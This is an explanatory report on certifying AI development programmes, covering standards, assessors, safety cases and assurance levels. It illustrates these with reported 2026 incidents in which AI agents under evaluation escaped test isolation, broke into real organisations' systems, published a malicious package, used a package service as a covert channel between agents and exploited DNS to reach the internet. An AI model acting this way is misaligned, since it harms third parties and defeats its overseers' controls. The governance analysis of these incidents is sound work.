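# Certification of AI research and development programmes, voluntary and mandatory

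## What it means to certify an AI development programme

Certification is a formal statement, based on an assessment, that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria. Household appliances carry certificates for energy efficiency, and factories hold them for quality management. An AI development programme is an organisation's continuing work of building AI: training, testing, internal use, security, and the decisions that govern them. A certifying body would examine how the organisation does this work and attest that it meets a safety standard, whether or not a particular product reaches the public. Developers could seek certification voluntarily, a law could require them to be assessed, or a public funder could refuse money to those without a certificate.

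### A certificate and its neighbours

Before Anthropic, an American AI company, releases one of its Claude models, it runs cybersecurity evaluations. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The score measures one model under one set of conditions. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The exercise fits this definition, which does not require anyone to decide whether the score is good enough.

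In an audit, the auditor gathers information about an object and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand. Two outside reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report come close to this, though they differ considerably in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the company's internal report alone, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic cut nothing. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) rested on much more, because Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

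To certify an object, a third party must also decide that it fulfils the requirements and issue a statement saying so. The statement has a scope, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. Reducing the audit to a yes within that scope makes a certificate useful to people who will never read the audit, but it also leaves out findings like the one METR reported in November, that risk was low overall and a threshold had plausibly been crossed.

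Accreditation is one level above certification, because an accreditation body attests that a certifier or assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. If a government office accredited METR to examine frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), outsiders would learn about METR but not about developers such as Anthropic.

A licence is the state's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A certificate on its own does not give that permission, and ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. People confuse the two because a legislature can make a certificate a condition for getting a licence.

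ISO/IEC also reserve the word "certification" for attestation by a third party, which must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. If Anthropic stated that it met a standard, that would be a declaration, even if a consultant under its control had done the checking. Checks by a purchaser, or by a regulator acting for consumers, count as second-party, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no word for a second party's attestation. An attestation by a research funder that inspects its own grantees plausibly belongs to this unnamed category.

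### Who does what

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the word more loosely, so that a developer can "self-certify". The roles it describes apply under either usage. The object is what is being examined, here Anthropic's development programme. The applicant, here Anthropic, controls the object and seeks the certificate. The assessor, which could be METR or a commercial auditor, finds out whether the object meets the criteria. The certifier issues the certificate, and might be a government agency relying on the assessor's findings. The audience is everyone the certificate should inform, such as customers, insurers and regulators.

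The organisation that assesses a programme can also certify it, which avoids handing the assessment to a separate certifier. Applicants can also certify their own programmes, but this creates a conflict of interest. Cihon and colleagues think audits and liability law can sometimes limit that conflict.

The five roles do not include whoever writes the criteria. ISO/IEC call that body the scheme owner, and it does not have to certify anything itself. ISO, for example, publishes standards, but external bodies issue the certificates.

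### What outsiders cannot see

The audience needs a certifier because it knows less than the applicant. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Cihon and colleagues divide it into a selection problem (identifying a good supplier) and a monitoring problem (checking that the supplier does what it agreed to do).

Some attributes of a product, called credence attributes, become apparent only across many cases. For example, a single user can't tell from a handful of conversations whether a model treats different groups of people fairly, but an organisation that collects thousands of cases can. Other attributes, called "Potemkin" attributes after the sham villages of Russian legend, can't be observed from outside at all. The standard example is how a product was made. A customer could use Claude every day for a year and learn nothing about how thoroughly Anthropic tested it, or how well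 the company isolated the machines on which it ran the tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration had given Claude models access to the open internet during capture-the-flag exercises, and that they had used it to gain unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. By the time it published, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

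Anthropic had not noticed the three incidents either. The earliest dated from April, and the company found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI. That search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

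Here the insider learned something by preparing records for an outsider, which complicates the textbook account in which only the outsider lacks information. This is one case, but it suggests that an assessment can inform the applicant as well as the audience.

Could developers simply publish more? Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think that publication cannot do the job alone, since companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details confidential and it takes expertise to interpret them. They want third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to evaluate systems and practices against standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. (They would grade such audits by AI Assurance Level, a scale of how much confidence an audit can support.)

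Anthropic's disclosures illustrate a further limit, because readers had no way to tell that the company's first account was wrong. In July the company judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' disposition to act as intended. By September, after a fuller investigation, it had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they took harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task. To its credit, Anthropic corrected itself, but anyone who relied on the first account was misinformed for six weeks.

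### Two ways for a certificate to mislead

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic had held a certificate that required it to run its cybersecurity evaluations without internet access. The paperwork would have shown compliance, because the prompts described the machines as offline. In fact the machines were online, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew. Cihon and colleagues call this symbol-substance decoupling, where an applicant holds a certificate without meeting its criteria. Their example is "ethics washing", where a company proclaims principles that it does not enforce. The Anthropic case is more awkward for a certifier because it required no pretence. The term also covers the opposite error, where a certifier rejects an applicant that meets the criteria.

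The criterion could instead require the developer to audit its models for misalignment before release. Anthropic did this, but the audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One reason, which Anthropic later identified, was that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. A certificate based on this criterion would have been accurate, but the danger would have remained. This is means-ends decoupling, in which the applicant meets the criteria but the criteria do not produce the intended result.

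Cihon and colleagues trace means-ends decoupling to three kinds of mistake in the criteria. Uniform rules may ignore local circumstances, rigid rules may stop an applicant from finding something better, and narrow rules may push the harm somewhere else, which they call the waterbed effect. The waterbed effect is the main concern in AI testing. Anthropic runs cybersecurity evaluations to learn which safeguards a model needs, and it runs them without the product's safeguards so that it can measure the model's underlying ability. A standard that required more of these tests, without any rule about where they run, would have created more opportunities for a break-in.

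The remedies for the two failures conflict. Precise criteria are easy to check but easily become outdated. Cihon and colleagues recommend putting less weight on rigid rules and more on the applicant's internal culture, so that its staff do the right thing in situations nobody foresaw. That may well be right, but a culture is much harder for an assessor to verify than a network setting.

### Why the programme and not only the released model

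Certifying a model would be simpler than certifying a development programme, because a model is fairly well defined. Cihon and colleagues surveyed seven certification programmes and proposals in 2021. Most covered AI systems or individuals who had taken a course, and two covered organisations. Some examined the development process to a degree, but none was designed to certify the process itself.

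A certificate for released models could not have covered what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

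The contributing causes also lay in the programme. Axios reports that during one training run, models sometimes received positive rewards after using unintended methods, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behaviour. An internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission about two months before the company connected its models to the breach. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen. Tests of a finished model cannot measure whether an organisation gets worrying observations to someone with the authority to stop a run.

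Anthropic's four incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. In the incident that troubled Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. All four incidents happened during evaluations like those the company runs before release, so the harm arose from the safety testing itself.

Ordinary internal use is also part of the problem, though there is less evidence of harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the break-ins.

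Outside testers run the same risk, so assessors who test models need containment rules of their own. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents acting against real people and organisations during one of the institute's routine evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some filters, and it did not think any real-world harm had resulted. A certificate for Anthropic's programme would not cover AISI's test machines unless the standard also governed the terms on which developers provide models to testers.

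Brundage and colleagues had argued more generally in January, months before these disclosures, that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and that harm can come from a model the public never uses. They call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Cihon and colleagues add that, in the longer term, AI systems may come to match or exceed people across many domains, and people may then be unable to make the corrections a certifier calls for. In that case, certification might have a role only during development, while humans are still in control.

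A programme is harder to certify than a model because its boundaries are less clear and it keeps changing. An assessor can end up certifying only that the right documents exist. In June 2026 both companies had isolation measures on paper, so a document review might well have passed them. Certifying the programme brings the test environments and the chain of command within the assessor's remit, but does not ensure that anyone examines them properly. The assessor will still want model evaluations as part of the evidence.

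### From free choice to prior approval

The incidents also change who certification is for. Hugging Face was a bystander, not a prospective customer, when OpenAI's agents entered its servers. Voluntary schemes depend mostly on demand from customers, and a bystander has no purchase to withhold. That is an argument for some degree of compulsion. The same standard and assessor can be used at each degree, with different consequences for developers that refuse assessment or fail it.

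| Arrangement | If Anthropic declines the assessment | If Anthropic fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | It breaks no law, but may lose customers who want a certificate | It gets no certificate, and the work goes on |
| Funding condition | It forgoes the public money | It forgoes the public money, and other work goes on |
| Mandatory assessment | It breaks the law | The consequence depends on the law, and the work may go on |
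| Prior approval | It may not do the work | It may not do the work until it passes |

The order of the rows is approximate. A funding condition has little effect on a company funded by private investment, but it would be almost as binding as a legal requirement for a university laboratory that pays its staff out of grants.

Governments can use several of these arrangements at once. Cihon and colleagues read the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI as proposing voluntary self-certification for low-risk uses and compulsory third-party assessment for high-risk ones. CDEI, then the UK government's data ethics centre, drew on interviews with experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It found that regulation creates the need for certification in fields such as nuclear safety and medical devices, while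 elsewhere companies seek certificates to stand out from competitors. It thought the two could be combined, with a voluntary scheme that goes beyond the legal minimum. Cihon and colleagues report higher compliance under mandatory programmes, and some findings that voluntary ones are more cost-effective.

### Early proposals

Such proposals predate today's models by years. Cihon and colleagues credit Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) with proposing boards to oversee AI research, similar to those that review research on human subjects. They cite Scherer (2016) for the idea that tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, can strengthen a voluntary scheme. In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a "Turing Certification" that came closer to certifying a programme, because third-party auditors would check the company and its development processes as well as the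 product. Australia had not adopted it by 2021.

In the summer of 2020, Malta's government launched a voluntary scheme to certify AI systems for particular uses. Applicants had to describe how they developed and maintained the system and how they governed the company, and to identify the responsible administrator. In most cases the system also needed a "harness" to handle specified kinds of failure and a "forensic node", a log of its activity stored physically within Maltese jurisdiction. A dedicated regulator would review each application and an accredited auditor would confirm it. The designers expected demand from government purchasers, businesses and consumers to attract applicants, but nobody had applied by the time Cihon and colleagues finished their survey in May 2021.

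The scheme was less than a year old by then, so the empty list is weak evidence about voluntary certification in general. It does fit a pattern CDEI found. In the sectors it studied, certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because principles, standards and assessment methods have to come first. In July 2023 CDEI doubted that voluntary AI schemes had enough to certify against. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was still awaiting approval.

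## The standards a programme can be assessed against

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, five months after CDEI doubted that there were enough standards for voluntary AI schemes to certify against. A certifier can now choose among four kinds of standard, which differ most in who decides what level of safety is sufficient. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and a standard from the French laboratory LNE covers the process of building it. A certifier could also hold a developer to its own published safety framework, or require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

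### ISO/IEC 42001 and the scope of its certificates

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs part of its work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, as Anda Bologa summarises it for the think tank CEPA, a company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Clauses 4 to 10 set out the duties under headings such as leadership, planning and support, according to *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide by the certification firm Schellman. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. The company itself declares which of these controls apply to it, in a document called a Statement of Applicability.

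Auditors rely mostly on documents and interviews. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, they first review policies and paperwork for a day or two, then typically spend one to three weeks interviewing staff and observing how the processes run. To check that a company meets its duty to assess risks, they would look for dated assessments, a named owner for each risk, and some sign that the company acted on what it found.

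A certificate's scope determines what it covers, and large companies tend to define the scope by product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists four services under its certificate: Amazon Bedrock (through which customers use AI models), the workplace assistant Amazon Q Business, and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* describe the certificate as covering the company's AI management process over those services. The list includes no training runs or research machines. In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit, a shorter check between full assessments, with no findings. This good result applies only to the management of those four services. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

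A reader may need other documents besides the certificate. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which the certifier issued to the software firm Automation Anywhere, relates to the firm's management system "as defined by the scope". It runs for three years and refers to version 1.2 of the firm's Statement of Applicability, which a reader has to find to learn which controls the firm had declared applicable.

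Anthropic also has one of these certificates, which it announced in January 2025 and described as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks (Anthropic, 2025). Its models' four break-ins all happened later, in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date and a description of the standard but no scope, so readers can't tell whether the certificate covers the machines on which Anthropic runs cybersecurity evaluations.

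Even if it does, the auditor may not have made a mistake. Danny Manimbo, who leads Schellman's ISO work, explains in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard neither regulates AI outputs nor mandates specific technical approaches. A company could list "a model reaches the internet during a test" as a risk, assign it an owner, record the mistaken belief that the test machines are offline, and still conform. The auditor checks that the company has an orderly way of deciding what level of safety is enough, but the company sets that level itself.

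### LNE's certification of the building process

LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, runs a voluntary scheme designed to certify the AI development process itself. Cihon and colleagues found no scheme of this kind in 2021. The scheme came out of a working group of developers, evaluators and users that LNE formed in 2020. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* sets out the scheme, which covers machine-learning functions in every sector.

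The standard divides the work into four processes. In design, the developer turns a customer's requirements into a functional specification. In development, the developer turns the specification into a version ready for evaluation. Evaluation checks that version against the specification before deployment, and maintenance keeps the system within the specification afterwards, because performance can degrade in use. An auditor can so follow a single function from the customer's request through the records on data quality to the test protocol, the metrics and the monitoring after release. This gives the auditor more specific things to check than a duty to "assess risks" would. Crédit Agricole, a French bank, had its project method certified, and two of its managers call this an essential step in preparing for the EU's AI Act.

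The weak point is the specification. LNE deliberately leaves requirements for the AI functions themselves out of the standard, because they depend on the use. If nobody specifies that a system must refuse a dangerous request, the developer can build, test and maintain it correctly without that refusal. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, which have no single use to specify. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach had no customer, and an evaluator who checked only whether it had solved its task might have recorded a success.

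LNE's sequence would be more useful at a frontier developer if an assessor applied it to the test environment as well as the model. The specification would forbid any route from the environment to the internet, the evaluation would test whether it is possible to get out, and maintenance would repeat those tests after every change of configuration. LNE's four definitions don't require this. They concern whether a system conforms, but the harm in July 2026 came from running the evaluation.

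### Holding a developer to its own framework

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Some laws now require large developers to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements that recur across these frameworks, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, oversight arrangements, and a procedure for updating the policy.

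The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

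OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. OpenAI means that Astra, when suitably equipped, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. An assessor can check much of this by asking for the test results behind the designation, the advisory group's recommendation, the leaders' decision, and proof that the extra safeguards were running on the date the company gave.

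A developer assessed against its own framework chooses the standard it has to meet. OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "sufficiently minimized" without attaching a number to it, and the company's leaders could reject every recommendation from the advisory group and still comply. The April 2025 news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) describes a further clause under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although the company promised to remain more protective. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the whole document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company may reasonably do any of these things, but a certificate of compliance with its own framework shows only that it did what it said it would, which is easier the less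 it promised.

There was also a gap in coverage, because the duty to have safeguards during development begins only when a model is designated Critical. OpenAI first gave a model that designation about two months after the breach, so in July the duty did not yet apply to any of its models. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI (2026) presents this document as an application of the first framework to particular legal obligations. A certifier could close such gaps by publishing minimum contents for every framework, but it would then be writing its own standard.

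### Safety cases and the missing number

In a safety case, the developer has to argue that a specific activity is safe enough, and the assessor looks for flaws in the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

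Someone still has to define "safe enough". According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This gives an assessor a level of severity, but a threshold also needs a probability and a period, because a one-in-ten chance per year of 50 deaths calls for a different decision than a one-in-a-million chance.

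Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious harm per training run. The developer argues that harm occurs only if the model escapes its isolation and the monitoring misses the escape. If each failure has a 1-in-100 chance per run and the two are independent, the chance of harm is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which meets the limit. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at evading the monitoring. If it evades the monitoring in one escape out of ten, the chance of harm rises to 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

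These figures are invented, but safeguards do fail together in practice. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how in July OpenAI's agents wrote files to an internal service for software packages, using it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. They also reached the internet through the same service. A safety case that treated the separation between agents and the separation from the internet as independent would have been wrong. An assessor therefore wants evidence about what could defeat several safeguards at once, more than evidence about each safeguard alone, such as isolation tests or the monitor's detection rate. The worst error in a safety case is to omit a hazard because nobody thought of it, and no calculation over the listed hazards will reveal the omission.

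### OpenAI's November 2026 commitments as requirements

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It comes closer than either of the company's frameworks to something an assessor could use. According to 日本時事新聞, it separates research, in which models stay in isolated environments, from internal deployment, in which staff use them for real work, and from public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI also says that it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

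| Commitment | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training has no internet access | No training machine has a working route to the outside | Network settings, and escape attempts that the assessor designs |
| A safety review precedes each new stage | Every model has a dated review before its first use at that stage | Access logs, which the assessor compares with review dates |
| A central system halts models within 35 seconds | Any research workload stops in time, and all stop if the system itself fails | Unannounced drills on workloads that the assessor picks |
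| Safety documentation, ideally a safety case, supports continued training | The document names hazards, safeguards and the accepted risk, and a person with power to refuse has signed it | The document, the objections to it, and any refusals |
| OpenAI investigates every breach of a safeguard, harmful or not | Every confirmed breach has an investigation file | Alert logs, which the assessor compares with the files |

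The halt system is the easiest to test. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connecting every research workload in which a model produces output. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

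The 35-second limit for halting a model is measured from when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, yet the job ran for two and a half hours before it stopped. A halt system that met the 35-second limit would have saved almost none of that time. The better criterion is the time from the first alert to the model's last output.

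The staged review is harder to assess. An assessor can easily establish that a review took place before staff began using a model, but the commitment becomes a real test only if OpenAI writes down beforehand which results would keep a model in isolation. A model that leaves isolation gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Outsiders may soon learn more, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce had begun evaluating its alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

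### One criterion from start to finish

An assessor can't apply even a clear-sounding rule, such as "no training run above a set size starts without a recorded risk review", until somebody defines nearly all of its terms.

The set size here is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure chosen for illustration. A developer could avoid the requirement by splitting a large run into smaller ones, so successive runs on the same model count together if no review has covered them. A run "starts" when its first job begins on the computing cluster. A "risk review" lists the hazards, the safeguards and the decision, and comes from a named person who does not report to the leader of the run. "Recorded" means stored in a system that keeps its edit history, so that nobody can backdate a review unnoticed.

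The assessor first asks for twelve months of job records from the cluster's scheduling software, along with the computing bills to check them against, and then asks for the reviews. The order matters because an assessor who starts from a list of reviews will not find runs that have no review.

Suppose the records show 40 runs above the limit. Comparing their start dates with their review dates takes minutes, so the assessor checks all 40. If four runs had no review, a random sample of 12 would miss all four about 22% of the time. Reading a review properly takes expertise, so the assessor reads only a sample, such as those for the five largest runs and seven others chosen at random. The assessor also looks at runs just below the limit, in case the developer has split larger runs to stay under it.

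The assessor finds that thirty-eight runs pass. Run 17 fails because it began on 3 March and its review is dated 5 March. The developer restarted run 31 from a saved copy with a new training method, relying on an old review. This is a failure if a restart counts as a new run, but the requirement does not define whether it does. The assessor reports the facts and refers the question to the body that wrote the standard.

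The developer could correct the problem by setting the scheduler to refuse any large job without a review number, and the assessor could test this by trying to launch a large job without one. Writing a review afterwards with a better date would not correct the problem.

A programme could pass all 40 checks and still have machines that are online, because a review that wrongly describes them as offline satisfies the requirement. The standard could require each review to cite a test of the isolation, which the assessor would then repeat. A rule about training runs would also not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation.

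### Process or outcome

All of this concerns the developer's process. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want certificates to rest on outcomes, meaning a deployed system's real effects on people and institutions over time. Benchmark scores and red-team results don't qualify because they describe a system under controlled conditions. The paper compares AI to cars, which buyers trust because of how they perform on the road as well as how they were built. It would also require evidence of benefit as well as avoided harm.

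The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of experts, similarly argues that management standards for AI concentrate on how a company makes and carries out decisions, without making clear whether the goal is safety, efficiency or profit. The group thinks governments have to set the goals because standards bodies are the wrong place to do it.

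Both criticisms apply to ISO/IEC 42001. But an outcome certificate would need data that nobody yet collects, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves document the obstacles. Capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, few arrangements exist for monitoring systems after release, and the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting failures.

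This problem is worse when incidents are rare. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. By a standard statistical rule, *n* runs without an incident allow 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Anthropic would therefore need about 141,000 runs without an incident to show that it had brought the rate below one in 47,000. This calculation assumes that future models behave like past ones and that the search catches every incident, which Anthropic's first search did not. Assessors also can't wait for data on incidents that kill 50 people, because the purpose is to prevent them.

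Counting incidents also rewards developers for not looking. Under a crude outcome standard, Anthropic's discovery of its fourth incident would have lowered its grade.

Measuring how well the safeguards perform is a more promising approach. An assessor can stage escape attempts and count how many the monitoring catches, or time how long a warning from staff takes to reach someone who can stop a run. These measures are more closely related to harm than documents are, and assessors can take them before anyone gets hurt. They are still proxies, because a more capable model's real escape attempt may look nothing like a staged one. Certifiers would do well to test performance wherever they can, use process criteria for the rest, and avoid presenting either as proof of low risk.

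### Whether it is too early

It may be too early to fix standards. In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute listed doubts about whether the coming standards were ready for AI, and later events lend those doubts some support. OpenAI began rewriting its framework 16 months after the April 2025 version. After the July breach, 日本時事新聞 reports, the company concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. A certifier that had fixed its criteria that spring might have required only isolation, and developers would have spent money to meet an inadequate standard.

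Developers have not agreed on the measures among themselves either. OpenAI said in September that it would work on standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. On 30 November it proposed shared limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

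The usual reply is to start with what exists and revise it on a schedule. The Schwartz Reisman Institute itself thought that effective first schemes could build on existing work in governance, management and risk. Developers have little reason to object to revision in principle, since their own frameworks commonly include periodic updates, according to METR. A certifier could put lasting duties, such as a review before every large run, in the main text of the standard, and put figures and test methods in an annex that it revises every year, and sooner after a serious incident. The certifier could then have added a monitoring requirement to the isolation requirement within months of the July breach.

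Revising a standard has drawbacks. Each round reopens the argument over the numbers, and the best-informed participants work for the companies under assessment. Certificates from different years may also attest to different things, so each should name the edition of the standard, much as A-LIGN names the version of the Statement of Applicability. If nobody can yet measure how well people can monitor a model, revising the standard every year only produces a new guess each time, so the certifier should leave that criterion out and say so on the certificate.

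## How an assessor examines a programme

An assessor has to connect each requirement in a standard to evidence of what the developer actually does. This section uses the example of Pellworth, an invented developer with 300 employees. Pellworth sells access to one general-purpose model, trains a larger research model that it does not plan to release, and tests both on isolated machines built by a contractor. A large customer wants to see a certificate, so Pellworth applies for one.

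### Application and scope

The application lists Pellworth's models, computing sites, contractors and recent incidents. The assessor checks this list against a year of computing bills to find any models Pellworth left out. Pellworth also proposes a scope that covers the released model and the team that maintains it.

The assessor should reject that scope. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company, and all four could happen under Pellworth's proposal. The released model may be the company's best-behaved one, while the research model runs with fewer safeguards. The configuration tested may differ from the one customers use, since a new tool or a looser filter changes behaviour without changing the model. Safe parts can be unsafe in combination, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a single chat but helps once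 other software has split the request into many small ones. A company can also protect its product well but its stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly, and the product's safeguards don't restrict a thief who takes the weights. Pellworth agrees to include the research model, the storage and the contractor's machines.

The contract then sets out the questions, the measures and what will count as a pass, before anyone sees a result. Brundage and colleagues borrow this from the sciences, where researchers register a study's design in advance so that they can't adjust it to fit the data. They also want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected, which conflicts a little with fixing the questions in advance. A workable compromise is to let the assessor add questions at any time, recording the date and the reason, but not to let either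 side remove any.

### Four levels of assurance

The parties also have to decide how thorough the assessment will be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and at higher levels the assessor relies less on the company's own statements.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
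| Access | The model's inputs and outputs, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Full internals of every model; training data; any system, decision or relevant employee; internal safety communications | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice |
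| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware verification; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
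| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
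| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
| Feasible (January 2026 estimate) | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

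Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. For the AAL-2 date, they assumed investment in protecting trade secrets and in standard methods, and for the two later dates, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The second group could, for example, consist of companies that had, within the past year, built a system no more than three months behind the best. Pellworth is well outside that group, but AAL-2 is still the lowest level that fits the certificate it wants, whatever the size of its models. A certificate for a development programme covers the rest of the company as well, and an AAL-1 auditor learns little about that because the audit examines a particular system. AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, which is a serious expense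 for a company with 300 employees, though a small one for OpenAI.

### How deep audits have gone since January

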